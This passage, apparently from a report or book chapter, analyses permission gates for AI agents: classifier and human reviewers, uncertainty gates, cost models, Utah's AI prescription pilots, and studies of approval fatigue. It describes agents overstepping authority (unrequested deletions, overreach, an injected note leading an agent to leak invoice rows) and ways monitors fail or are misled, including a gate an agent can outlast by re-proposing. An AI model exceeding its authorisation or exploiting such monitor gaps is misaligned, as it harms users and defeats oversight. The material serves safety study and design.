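The reviewer also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. The remaining 0.9% is only a rough false-positive rate, since users sometimes approve things they shouldn't. It isn't comparable with Anthropic's 0.4%, because that figure covers ordinary tool calls, while OpenAI's reviewer receives only actions that cross the sandbox boundary. The reviewer denies 0.07% of all Codex actions.

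The sandbox keeps the number of reviews manageable, but the reviewer never checks for harm that the agent can do inside it. OpenAI's testers could sometimes mislead the reviewer, and the company warns that the reviewer does not protect against a model that strategically hides its aims.

### Gates that use uncertainty

A gate can also use a model's confidence to allow actions that look certain and escalate doubtful ones. One measure of confidence is the probability that a language model assigns to each possible next token. For example, a model might assign a probability of 0.97 to "yes" when asked whether the user requested a cancellation.

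*Think Before You Act* (2026) builds a gate on these probabilities and tests it on the τ²-bench customer-service tasks. Before deployment, a large model turns the company's policy into yes/no questions, a rule that combines the answers, and code that checks facts in the tool records. When the agent proposes a write, the code runs and a decision model called Kev answers the questions. Kev returns probabilities instead of generating text, which keeps the estimated cost below a fifth of a cent per task. The gate counts an answer as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 0.05 or less. If the gate flags a call, it returns the call to the agent with the reasons.

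After two rejections, however, the gate lets the next proposal through unchecked so that it can't block the agent indefinitely. An agent that keeps proposing the same forbidden write will eventually execute it. That may be acceptable when the aim is to complete more tasks, but not when the action is irreversible.

Rules attached to writes miss skipped troubleshooting steps in the telephone-support tasks, so a further check runs before the agent gives up or transfers the customer. All eight agents did better with this check, and the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose by an average of 16.9 points. The gain may depend on which model simulates the customer. With a different model in that role, the change was −1.8 points (confidence interval −7.9 to 4.4).

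The airline results were mixed, and the probabilities may have contributed less than the code. With GPT-4.1 as the agent and one trial per task, the success rate was 50.0% without a gate, 57.1% with the questions alone, 68.0% with the code alone and 72.0% with both. For another agent, gpt-oss-120b, random flags improved consistency as much as the full gate did, so that agent apparently benefited from the chance to reconsider, whether or not the gate had found a real fault.

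A probability threshold works as intended only if the probabilities are calibrated. This means that of all the answers to which the model gives probability *p*, a share *p* are correct:

P(correct | stated probability = *p*) = *p*.

Nothing guarantees this, and a model can be calibrated on average while being badly overconfident about one kind of request.

Another signal is agreement across repeated samples. The harness samples the agent's decision several times, with some randomness, and compares the answers. The gate lets the call proceed if all five samples select the same job to cancel, but should escalate if they select five different jobs, because the agent is probably guessing.

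A gate can also compare an action with past cases. A program converts each action into a list of numbers, so that similar actions lie close together, and then finds the nearest earlier ones. The gate sends an action to a person if it is unlike any earlier one and allows it if it resembles many approved ones. But similar commands may not be equally authorized. A command to delete remote branches can exactly match one approved last week even though today's user never asked for it. Auto mode's classifier makes a version of this mistake when it treats one approval as covering the next similar action.

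A consistent error passes all of these checks. Suppose a model always takes "clean up old branches" to include remote ones. It will assign that reading a high probability, repeat it in every sample, and find support in past cases where the user did mean remote branches. Taking the majority of several samples can even make an error more likely. If a model misreads a request 90% of the time, the majority of five independent samples will be wrong 99% of the time, whereas a 20% error rate would fall to about 6%.

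A gate's questions may also be the wrong ones. Among 260 proposed writes that the researchers labelled, 101 were incorrect, and 42 of those failed none of the compiled questions. The questions came from the company's policy, but these writes were wrong because they departed from what the customer had requested, so changing the probability threshold would not have caught them.

### Errors that the agent and the checker share

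Adding a second checker helps less when both make the same mistakes. If each misses a share *m* of harmful actions and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*).

When *m* is 17%, the chance that both miss an action is 2.9% if their misses are independent, 10% if the misses have a correlation of 0.5, and 17% if the two always miss the same actions.

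The same problem arises between an agent and its gate. If the agent proposes a harmful action because it misread the request, a gate built from a similar model may misread it in the same way. A miss rate measured on artificial attacks can fail to reflect this, because those attacks don't come from the agent's own misunderstanding. Auto mode missed a larger share of real overeager actions (17%) than of artificial leaks (5.7%), although the two sets also differ in other ways.

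An agent and the model checking it can make the same errors because they are similar. Ji and colleagues' test used Sonnet 4.6 as both the agent and the classifier, which may have raised the miss rate, but they tried no other classifier. Using a different type of model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Think Before You Act* cites a study by Rao and Callison-Burch in which a decision model's errors overlapped with those of ordinary language models acting as judges.

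The second model can also make the same mistake as the agent because both rely on the same information. Auto mode's classifier, for example, reads the same file of project instructions as the agent, so an outdated line that describes a live database as disposable may mislead both. Code that looks up the database's status would not be affected, which is a reason to combine even a good model with fixed rules.

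*Think Before You Act* provides a little direct evidence on models that check their own proposals. It compared four general-purpose language models as judges for the airline tasks. When GPT-4.1 judged its own calls, the success rate was 67.3%, the lowest of the four, compared with 72.0% for the best judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 did no worse with itself as judge than with most of the others. With 50 tasks and three runs of each, differences this small could be due to chance. The code checks, which were the same in every version, may also have caught many of the errors that an agent and its judge would have shared.

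## Matching the response to the stakes

When a gate suspects that an action is harmful, the harness can do more than run it or refuse it. The possible responses, ordered roughly by what they cost if the suspicion is mistaken, are:

1. Allow the action, which costs nothing beyond the check.
2. Allow it and log it for someone to read later.
3. Delay it for a fixed time, so that a person or a slower check can object.
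4. Deny it and give the agent a reason. The agent may find a permitted way to do the task.
5. Ask a person, who has to stop other work while the agent waits.
6. Fall back on a less harmful action, which usually gives the user a poorer result.
7. Stop everything with a circuit breaker, which also halts the harmless work in the same stream.

The order can change from case to case. Denying an action takes the machine only a moment, but if the agent finds no other way to finish, the user loses the whole task, which may be worth far more than a minute of a reviewer's time.

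### What fixes the stakes

Designers usually start by assessing an action's reversibility and its blast radius, meaning how much it could affect. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an "approval gate" that classifies actions by these two properties. The gate first applies rules that deny dangerous actions, then rules that allow low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. Huang and Zhou warn that a coarse classification blocks safe actions and that a very fine one is hard to maintain.

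Who bears the harm also matters. A company that wrongly refunds $40 loses its own money and can decide how many such mistakes to tolerate, but a patient who receives the wrong medicine had no say in how strict the gate should be.

Waiting also has a downside, and sometimes it is the largest one. Suppose an agent proposes at 2 a.m. to lock an account that an intruder is using. A gate that holds this action until a manager arrives at 9 a.m. gives the intruder seven more hours.

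### A cost model

A simple model shows how these facts lead to a choice between allowing an action, blocking it and asking a reviewer. It uses five quantities:

- *p*, the probability that the action is harmful;
- *L*, the loss if a harmful action takes effect;
- *C*, the cost of blocking a harmless action;
- *R*, the cost of one review;
- *h*, the share of harmful actions that the reviewer catches.

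Reversibility and blast radius mostly affect *L*, while the cost of waiting enters through *C* and *R*. Assume for now that reviewers never reject a harmless action. The expected costs are then:

- allow: *pL*
- block: (1 − *p*)*C*
- review: *R* + *p*(1 − *h*)*L*

Blocking an action has a downside only if the action was harmless, whereas a review always incurs *R*, and the loss still occurs if the reviewer misses a harmful action.

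Review is cheaper than allowing an action when *p*, the probability that the action is harmful, is above *R*/(*hL*), and cheaper than blocking it when *p* is below (*C* − *R*)/[(1 − *h*)*L* + *C*]. For example, if a harmful action causes a loss of $10,000 (*L*), blocking a harmless one costs $20 (*C*), a review costs $5 (*R*), and reviewers catch 90% of harmful actions (*h*), then review is the cheapest choice when *p* is between about 0.06% and 1.5%. The gate should allow the action below that range and block it above.

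Now suppose reviewers catch only 13.6%, a rate measured in one test of human reviewers. Review then becomes cheaper than allowing only above 0.37%, but by that point it already costs more than blocking, which overtakes it at 0.17%. No value of *p* makes review the cheapest choice:

| Probability of harm | Allow | Block | Review, *h* = 0.9 | Review, *h* = 0.136 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1.00 | $20.00 | $5.10 | $5.86 |
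| 0.1% | $10.00 | $19.98 | $6.00 | $13.64 |
| 1% | $100.00 | $19.80 | $15.00 | $91.40 |
| 5% | $500.00 | $19.00 | $55.00 | $437.00 |

The least useful catch rate follows from the same formulas. Review has its best chance where allowing and blocking cost the same, at *p* = *C*/(*L* + *C*). It is cheaper than both at that point only if

*h* > *R*/*C* + *R*/*L*,

which is about 25% here. The loss hardly affects this minimum when it is large, because *R*/*L* is then close to zero. What matters is how the price of a review compares with the price of a needless block.

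Real reviewers also reject a share *f* of harmless actions, which raises the cost of review by (1 − *p*)*fC*. With *f* at 10% and *h* at 90%, the range of *p* in which review is cheapest shrinks to between 0.08% and 1.3%.

Under the model, people shouldn't review every action. Most of an agent's actions have a very small *p*, so reviewing them would prevent too little harm to be worth the effort. Reviewing too much may also lower *h*. Huang and Zhou describe "approval fatigue", in which users who get too many prompts approve them by reflex. A company that reviews every file edit may therefore get worse reviews of the few actions that need them.

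### Base rates

The right value of *p* depends on how common harmful actions are and on what the gate has found. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. The gate misses 17% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 0.4% of harmless ones, the rates Anthropic reported for auto mode's two stages. The example is not a forecast for any real system, because the share of harmful actions is invented and Anthropic measured the two rates on different sets of actions.

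The gate catches about 8 of the 10 harmful actions and wrongly blocks about 40 of the 9,990 harmless ones. So only about 17% of the flagged actions are harmful, compared with about 0.017% of the actions the gate passes.

Before the check, *p* was 0.1%, which is inside the range where review by a 90% reviewer is cheapest. After it, *p* is either 17% or 0.017%, and both are outside the range. The total costs for the 10,000 actions, with the same losses as before, are:

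| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Allow everything | $100,000 |
| Send everything to a 90% reviewer | $60,000 |
| Send only flagged actions to that reviewer | about $25,500 |
| Block flagged actions | about $17,800 |

Asking a person to review the flagged actions costs more here than blocking them, because the reviewer lets through a tenth of the harmful ones. This result depends heavily on *C*. If a needless block cost $1,000 instead of $20, blocking the 40 false alarms alone would cost about $40,000, and review would be much cheaper.

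In every row that uses the gate, $17,000 of the cost comes from the 1.7 harmful actions the gate is expected to miss. The gate never flags those actions, so no choice of response can reduce this sum, but reducing *L* does. Huang and Zhou recommend nested limits on an agent, from an isolated process and restricted files to caps on its requests and budget. If such limits keep the loss from any one action to $50, review by a 90% reviewer is worth $5 only when *p* exceeds 11%.

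### Where expected cost misleads

Expected cost is an average over many decisions, so it is a poor guide when the worst outcome could put a company out of business. Suppose each action of a certain kind has a one in ten million chance of destroying a company worth $20 million. The expected loss is $2 per action, less than the price of a review, so an expected-cost comparison favors allowing the action without review. But if the company runs a million such actions a year, it has almost a 10% chance of going under each year. It is better to make the loss survivable, for instance with backups that the agent has no permission to delete, or to remove the agent's ability to take the action.

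Often nobody knows *p* well enough to use the model. To show with 95% confidence that *p* is below the 0.056% above which review is worthwhile, an operator would need to observe about 5,400 actions of the same kind with no harmful ones. Even that record would be weak evidence about attacks, because an attacker picks the cases that the gate handles badly. A new kind of action should therefore start with more review than the operator's best guess of *p* would justify.

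The model also sets the wrong threshold when the person who chooses its inputs doesn't bear the full loss. If a company expects to pay only a tenth of the $10,000, it will use an *L* of $1,000 and begin reviewing at 0.56%. Actions with a *p* between 0.056% and 0.56% will then run unreviewed, although reviewing them would cost less than the harm it prevents. Making the company liable for the full loss corrects the threshold. But adding up costs still lets small savings for many customers outweigh a serious injury to one of them, and that customer could reasonably ask for a limit that applies however large the savings are.

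### How often to check a long task

The model above applies to one action at a time. In a long task, an early mistake can spoil everything built on it, so the question becomes how many steps the agent should take before someone checks its work. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) addresses this question by minimising the user's time. It cites as a forerunner Horvitz's use of expected utility for single decisions.

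They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks each. When the final result was wrong, the users usually went back to the start and inspected the steps in order until they found the first error. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the rest. The researchers turned this pattern of confirming, diagnosing, correcting and redoing into a formula. Let *V*(*i*) be the least expected time to finish the task once the user has verified everything up to step *i*. If the next check comes after step *j*, the expected time is

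*T*(*i*, *j*) = confirm(*j*) + P(no error)·*V*(*j*) + Σ P(first error at *m*)·[diagnose(*i*+1 to *m*) + correct(*m*) + redo(*m* to *j*) + *V*(*m* − 1)],

where the sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. The best next check is the *j* that makes *T*(*i*, *j*) smallest. A program finds it by starting from the last step, where there is always a check, and working backwards.

In one of their examples, five steps have success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and each confirmation, inspection and repeated step takes one unit of time. Once the user has verified step 1, the program places checks after steps 2, 3 and 5. The researchers suggest updating the success rates as the user confirms or corrects the agent's work. A run of successes would then lead to fewer checks.

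Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people who supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, the scheduled checks reduced the average time for a task by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds. The reduction was about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle. When the error came late, the extra checks made the task 4.5% slower. Thirty-nine participants preferred the scheduled checks.

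The 13.5% saving seems to come only from runs in which the agent made an error. At the success rates the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have no errors, and in those runs extra checks only take time. The saving in ordinary use may therefore be smaller. On the other hand, first errors in real runs tend to come early, when checks help most, while the experiment spread them more evenly.

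The participants' intuitions about where checks belonged were unreliable. They wanted few checks on shopping because the task seemed trivial, but shopping had the highest error rate per step of the three tasks.

The schedule assumes that the user can fix any mistake by having the agent redo the work. It accounts only for time, so an email sent to the wrong person would count as a few lost seconds. Zhou and colleagues leave the problem of irreversible harm to future work, but they suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems. A harness can combine the two approaches by using the schedule for steps it can undo and always stopping for a check before steps it can't.

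### Applying the scheme

The same agent may need very different responses for different tools. The table applies the four facts to four actions. The responses are judgements, and a company with different potential losses or safeguards could reasonably choose differently.

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Blast radius | Who bears the harm | Cost of waiting | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a draft | Yes, from earlier versions | One document | The author | Constant interruption | Allow and log |
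| Sending a refund | Partly, if the customer returns the money | The amount, times the number of refunds | The company | An annoyed customer | Allow up to a limit, ask a person above it |
| Deleting production data | Only with a backup or an undo window | Everyone who uses the service | The company and its customers | Usually small | Deny unless the user named the target, then ask and delay |
| Renewing a prescription | Not after the patient has taken the drug | One patient, or many if the error repeats | The patient | Missed doses | Ask a doctor first, then reduce review drug by drug |

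**Editing a draft.** A bad edit takes the author a minute or two to fix, so even a high error rate doesn't justify reviewing every edit. It makes more sense to check at the end of a long series of edits, perhaps with one or two earlier checks set by a schedule like Zhou and colleagues'. Publishing the draft is a separate action with its own stakes.

If a reviewer catches 90% of bad refunds and each review costs $5, reviewing a $40 refund pays only if more than about 14% of such refunds are wrong. For a $2,000 refund, the threshold is 0.28%, and if more than 6.8% are wrong, the gate should block the refund outright. This supports the common practice of setting a limit on the amount. The limit should also apply to a running total, so that many small refunds can't get around it.

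**Deleting production data.** The choice is easier here because keeping an unwanted database for two more days only takes up a little storage, while deleting the wrong one can stop a business. The gate should deny the call when the user hasn't named that database. Nobody had named it in the PocketOS case. When the user has named it, the harness can still ask for confirmation and then delay the permanent erasure. The delay reduces *L* from the loss of the data to the harm from an outage, which may still be considerable. If the deletion is meant to remove leaked personal data from public view, waiting does harm, so it is better to hide the data at once and erase it later.

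### Prescription renewals in Utah

Renewing a prescription is the hardest of the four because the patient bears the harm from both a wrong renewal and a wrong refusal. They may keep taking a drug that has become dangerous or go without one they need. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which software from Doctronic, a health technology company, renews prescriptions.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all parties signed despite the word "Draft" in its title, describes how Doctronic's software renews prescriptions. The patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine. The software compares the label with electronic prescription records, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. It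 may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a new one, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. It must pass a case to a doctor if it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose, or if the case is complex or falls outside clinical guidelines. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

Human review shrinks in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every renewal after the software has issued it. After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The signed agreement sets the first threshold in patients, but *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review) gives it as 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, which would mean far more reviews.

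In the first phase, the software asks a person about every renewal. In the later phases, it allows and logs renewals, and its own decision to escalate becomes the main gate before the pharmacy. A review soon after issue can still prevent much of the harm, because a patient takes a renewed medicine over weeks. A monthly sample offers less protection, because a patient may have finished a 30-day supply before a doctor reviews the case, and doctors will review at most one renewal in ten.

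The thresholds also seem low for a list that ranges from vitamin C to apixaban, which prevents blood clots. If 250 patients came to no serious harm, this would show with 95% confidence only that the rate of serious harm was below about 1.2%. If all 1,250 came to no serious harm, the bound would be 0.24%. Either rate might be tolerable for a vitamin but not for a drug that can cause severe bleeding. The agreement has one schedule for everything on the list, and it sets no pass mark for the measures it names, such as how often the doctor and the software agree.

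Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter on 20 April 2026 asking the state to suspend the pilot. Officials refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because the pilot was still in its first phase and a doctor approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They added that reaching 250 patients is not enough to begin the second phase, because the software must also show consistent safety.

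The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page for the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, includes an undated update covering roughly the first three months. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. When doctors and the software disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as "minor-to-moderate" at most. Outside testers found possible weaknesses under deliberate misuse, and the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

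TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's figures after five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctors wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The software escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and doctors considered 31% of those escalations overcautious.

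These figures give rough error rates if the doctor's opinion counts as correct. Out of 1,000 requests, the software would recommend renewing 720, and a doctor would want more information on about 65 of those. It would escalate the other 280, about 193 of them correctly. It would miss about 65 of the 258 cases that needed a doctor, a false-negative rate of 25%, and escalate about 87 of the 742 that didn't, a false-positive rate of 12%.

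Most of these misses probably involve a small loss, so the figure of a quarter is less alarming than it sounds. A renewal without a recent laboratory result is usually harmless, so it would be wrong to combine the 9% disagreement with the loss from a severe drug reaction. According to slides from the State of Utah, doctors agreed with the software about as often as with each other, so part of the disagreement may reflect ordinary differences of opinion.

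A more serious problem is that the doctors judged each case from the information the software had gathered. If a patient forgets to mention a new medicine and the prescription records lack it, the software and the doctor can make the same mistake, and their agreement will look like success. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, considered whether to make the pilot conditional on access to the patient's existing health record. The state's slides later listed changes to the pilot, including improved health-record requirements, outside validation of the reported data, clearer liability terms and the removal of one drug from the list.

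On 5 October 2026 Utah announced three more clinical pilots. One of them, described in HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), lets software from Nolla Health prescribe eight acne creams and gels. Its review schedule resembles Doctronic's:

| Doctor's review | Doctronic renewals | Nolla acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Before issue | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
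| After issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Later sample | 5–10% a month | At least 10% a month |

The smaller early thresholds suit products whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The stakes make the later samples harder to justify, since acne creams get at least as much checking as drugs for heart failure. Part of the difference may be that Nolla's software writes new prescriptions, while Doctronic's only continues treatment a clinician has already chosen.

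Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes another new refill pilot, in which August AI's software will refill maintenance medicines for stable adults. At first, a licensed prescriber will review each refill before it reaches the patient. HealthDay reports that August AI needs written approval from regulators before it reduces human oversight. An official must therefore decide that the evidence is good enough, which can't be determined from a count of patients.

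## Human review

Human review is a gate whose verifier is a person. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found this kind of gate in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined in April 2026.

Some argue that people must stay involved in decisions about an LLM's actions because only the user knows what limits a vague request such as "fix this bug" was meant to have. This is a strong reason to ask users what they meant, but it doesn't show that people are good at noticing dangerous commands, which most approval prompts require them to do.

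A human reviewer needs time to read the request, information about what the action will do, authority to refuse it, and few enough cases to keep paying attention. Authority is easy to overlook, but an employee who must justify every refusal to a manager, and never an approval, will soon learn to approve. Time can run out even when the reviewer is in charge. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports one developer saying that, with three hours left to deliver some work, they would not read anything the agent wrote.

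### Anthropic's test of 1,053 reviewers

The largest test of human reviewers is an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026 alongside the outside tests of auto mode. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, in which they answered an agent's permission prompts in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which did not run even if approved. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

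The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. The other entries in this table follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
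| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding human review after the classifier would have stopped few additional commands. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (about 5%, middle column), so requiring both to approve would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Ordinary Claude Code users reject 3% of individual permission requests, most of which are probably harmless. The comparison is rough because the two groups are different, but it suggests that testers late in a session refused dangerous commands hardly more often than users refuse routine ones.

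There are several reasons to be careful with these results. Anthropic sells the product that won, and its announcement does not list the commands. The testers had none of their own code at risk, so a developer protecting a live database might read more closely. The commands were "clearly dangerous", which favours the classifier. On the ambiguous requests that Ji and colleagues wrote, the classifier missed 70% of the unauthorised actions it checked. A user who knows which job is theirs might do better on those requests.

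Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands in the same sessions, or how often the classifier would have blocked them. Without these false-positive rates, the comparison shows only how well each gate stops dangerous commands. The decline over a session is also less certain than it looks, because each tester met only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Unless the vendor randomized that command's position, the people who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start.

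Accounting for these objections could change the numbers a lot without reversing the result. To match the classifier, developers working on their own code would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. In auto mode, Claude Code returns to asking the user about each action after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. The user then at least knows that something has gone wrong, unlike the testers.

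### Approval rates and flagged sessions

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if only one in 1,000 were harmful. Anthropic contrasts this with plans, the outlines that Claude sometimes presents before starting work, which users reject 39% of the time. Users do push back, then, when they have something substantial to read. But they reject plans for many reasons, such as preferring a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger.

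Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had used the mode that bypasses permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode. Without a classifier, Claude's actions for these users would often have had no review.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. A 7 meant harm on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. At that level or above, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was higher with manual approval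 at every severity level.

These sessions were not randomly assigned to the two modes. If users follow Anthropic's advice and approve production changes by hand, the manual sessions will include more actions capable of serious harm. Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the pipeline flags. Suppose each mode had 10 seriously harmful sessions in every 10,000. If the pipeline flagged 160 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 420 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% despite the modes being equally safe. Anthropic publishes no counts that would rule this out, so the comparison adds little to the experiment's evidence.

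### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue and automation bias could explain why the testers approved so many dangerous commands. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and it can affect the first request of the day. The share of dangerous commands the testers rejected fell from 17% early in a session to 5% later, which looks like fatigue. But they approved 83% before they had much chance to tire, so shorter shifts would not have fixed most of the failure.

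Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect these problems to decades of research on automation. People are more likely to agree with a system if they see its answer before forming their own, and an approval prompt always presents the agent's choice first. Reviewers also lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening and what it implies, when they watch work instead of doing it. In 1983 Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator has when something goes wrong.

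Mitchell and colleagues want companies to rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue, and let them keep practising the task by hand. They want developers to add pauses at important points and help reviewers reorient themselves. These proposals fit the older research, but the paper doesn't test them on agents.

Reviewers' own accounts are more flattering than Anthropic's measurements. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. They could choose more than one answer:

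- 47.7% said they read requests carefully;
- 33.6% said they skim them;
- 20.6% said they approve by default;
- 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

People tend to overstate their diligence in surveys, so the last figure is probably too low. The figure matters for any harness that learns from earlier decisions, because a user who approves 40 package installations in a row may trust the agent or may have stopped reading, and the approvals look the same in the record. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference.

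### Rules that users write in advance

One way to reduce approval prompts is to let users set permissions once, before the agent starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

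The first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and escalated the rest. The third group first wrote rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private data.

| | Approve everything by hand | Model allows or asks | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
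| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time deciding | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The rules gave the weakest protection because most of them left the decision to the participant, who chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Of the 245 overreach actions in this group, the rules blocked 31 automatically, let 15 run and sent 199 to participants for a decision. Participants explicitly approved 133 of those, which made up most of the 148 overreach actions that took effect. The group with rules still reported feeling as much in control as the other groups.

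The model's decisions were fixed before the study. It escalated all seven overreach actions, so it had no false negatives as a detector, but participants then approved almost half of the resulting requests (142 of 308).

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned task didn't call for it, but users may want something extra. About 90% of those asked let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and many may have found that helpful. Stronger evidence of mistakes comes from the group with rules. In 56 cases, the assistant asked to do something the participant had said before the task that it should never do, and participants approved 24 of these requests.

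After adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved everything by hand (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked less than the model group, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited some participants after random assignment had ended and put them all in the group with rules, but the first 94 participants show the same pattern. This group's higher approval rate of 66.8% is harder to interpret because its members received prompts only for categories they had marked "ask".

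More precise rules might work better. Spending, for instance, included both a necessary airport ride and an unwanted lounge pass, so neither "allow" nor "never" suited the category. But imprecise rules can't be the full explanation. Every action that touched private data was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without stopping anything useful, yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask".

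### Showing consequences instead of commands

Even an attentive reviewer can fail if the approval prompt doesn't show what the action does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could lead to this. User review contributed to the problem in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompts contained too little information.

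In one example, a user asks Codex to replace the word "hello" in a single file. The approval prompt displays a shell script that checks whether the file exists, prints an error if it doesn't, edits the text and then searches for both words. It also includes an option to stop asking about that editing command. A short prompt can be just as unhelpful. Approving `python3 setup.py` permits whatever the script contains, so reading every word of the prompt may not be enough. Because the collection consists of failures, it can't show how often a prompt prevented damage.

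*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better prompts help. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent later asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, and nothing in the request reveals the problem, which depends on how the agent made the file.

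Consequence-oriented approval is an interface design that shows the reviewer the user's original restriction, with the exact pending action below it. A sentence then combines the action with its history, for example by stating that an attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer those rows to an auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind that sentence. The interface doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to judge whether it is one.

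Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces:

| What the prompt shows | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, user's restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
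| The same facts arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Rearranging the same information by consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted 7.9-point reduction has a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 with either interface. One sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

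Reviewers in this study refused 45% of harmful requests even with the worst prompt, far more than Anthropic's testers did. Half of all requests were harmful, so they quickly had reason to be suspicious. A reviewer who sees one harmful request in a thousand would probably do worse with all four interfaces, and the study can't show how much of the benefit would remain.

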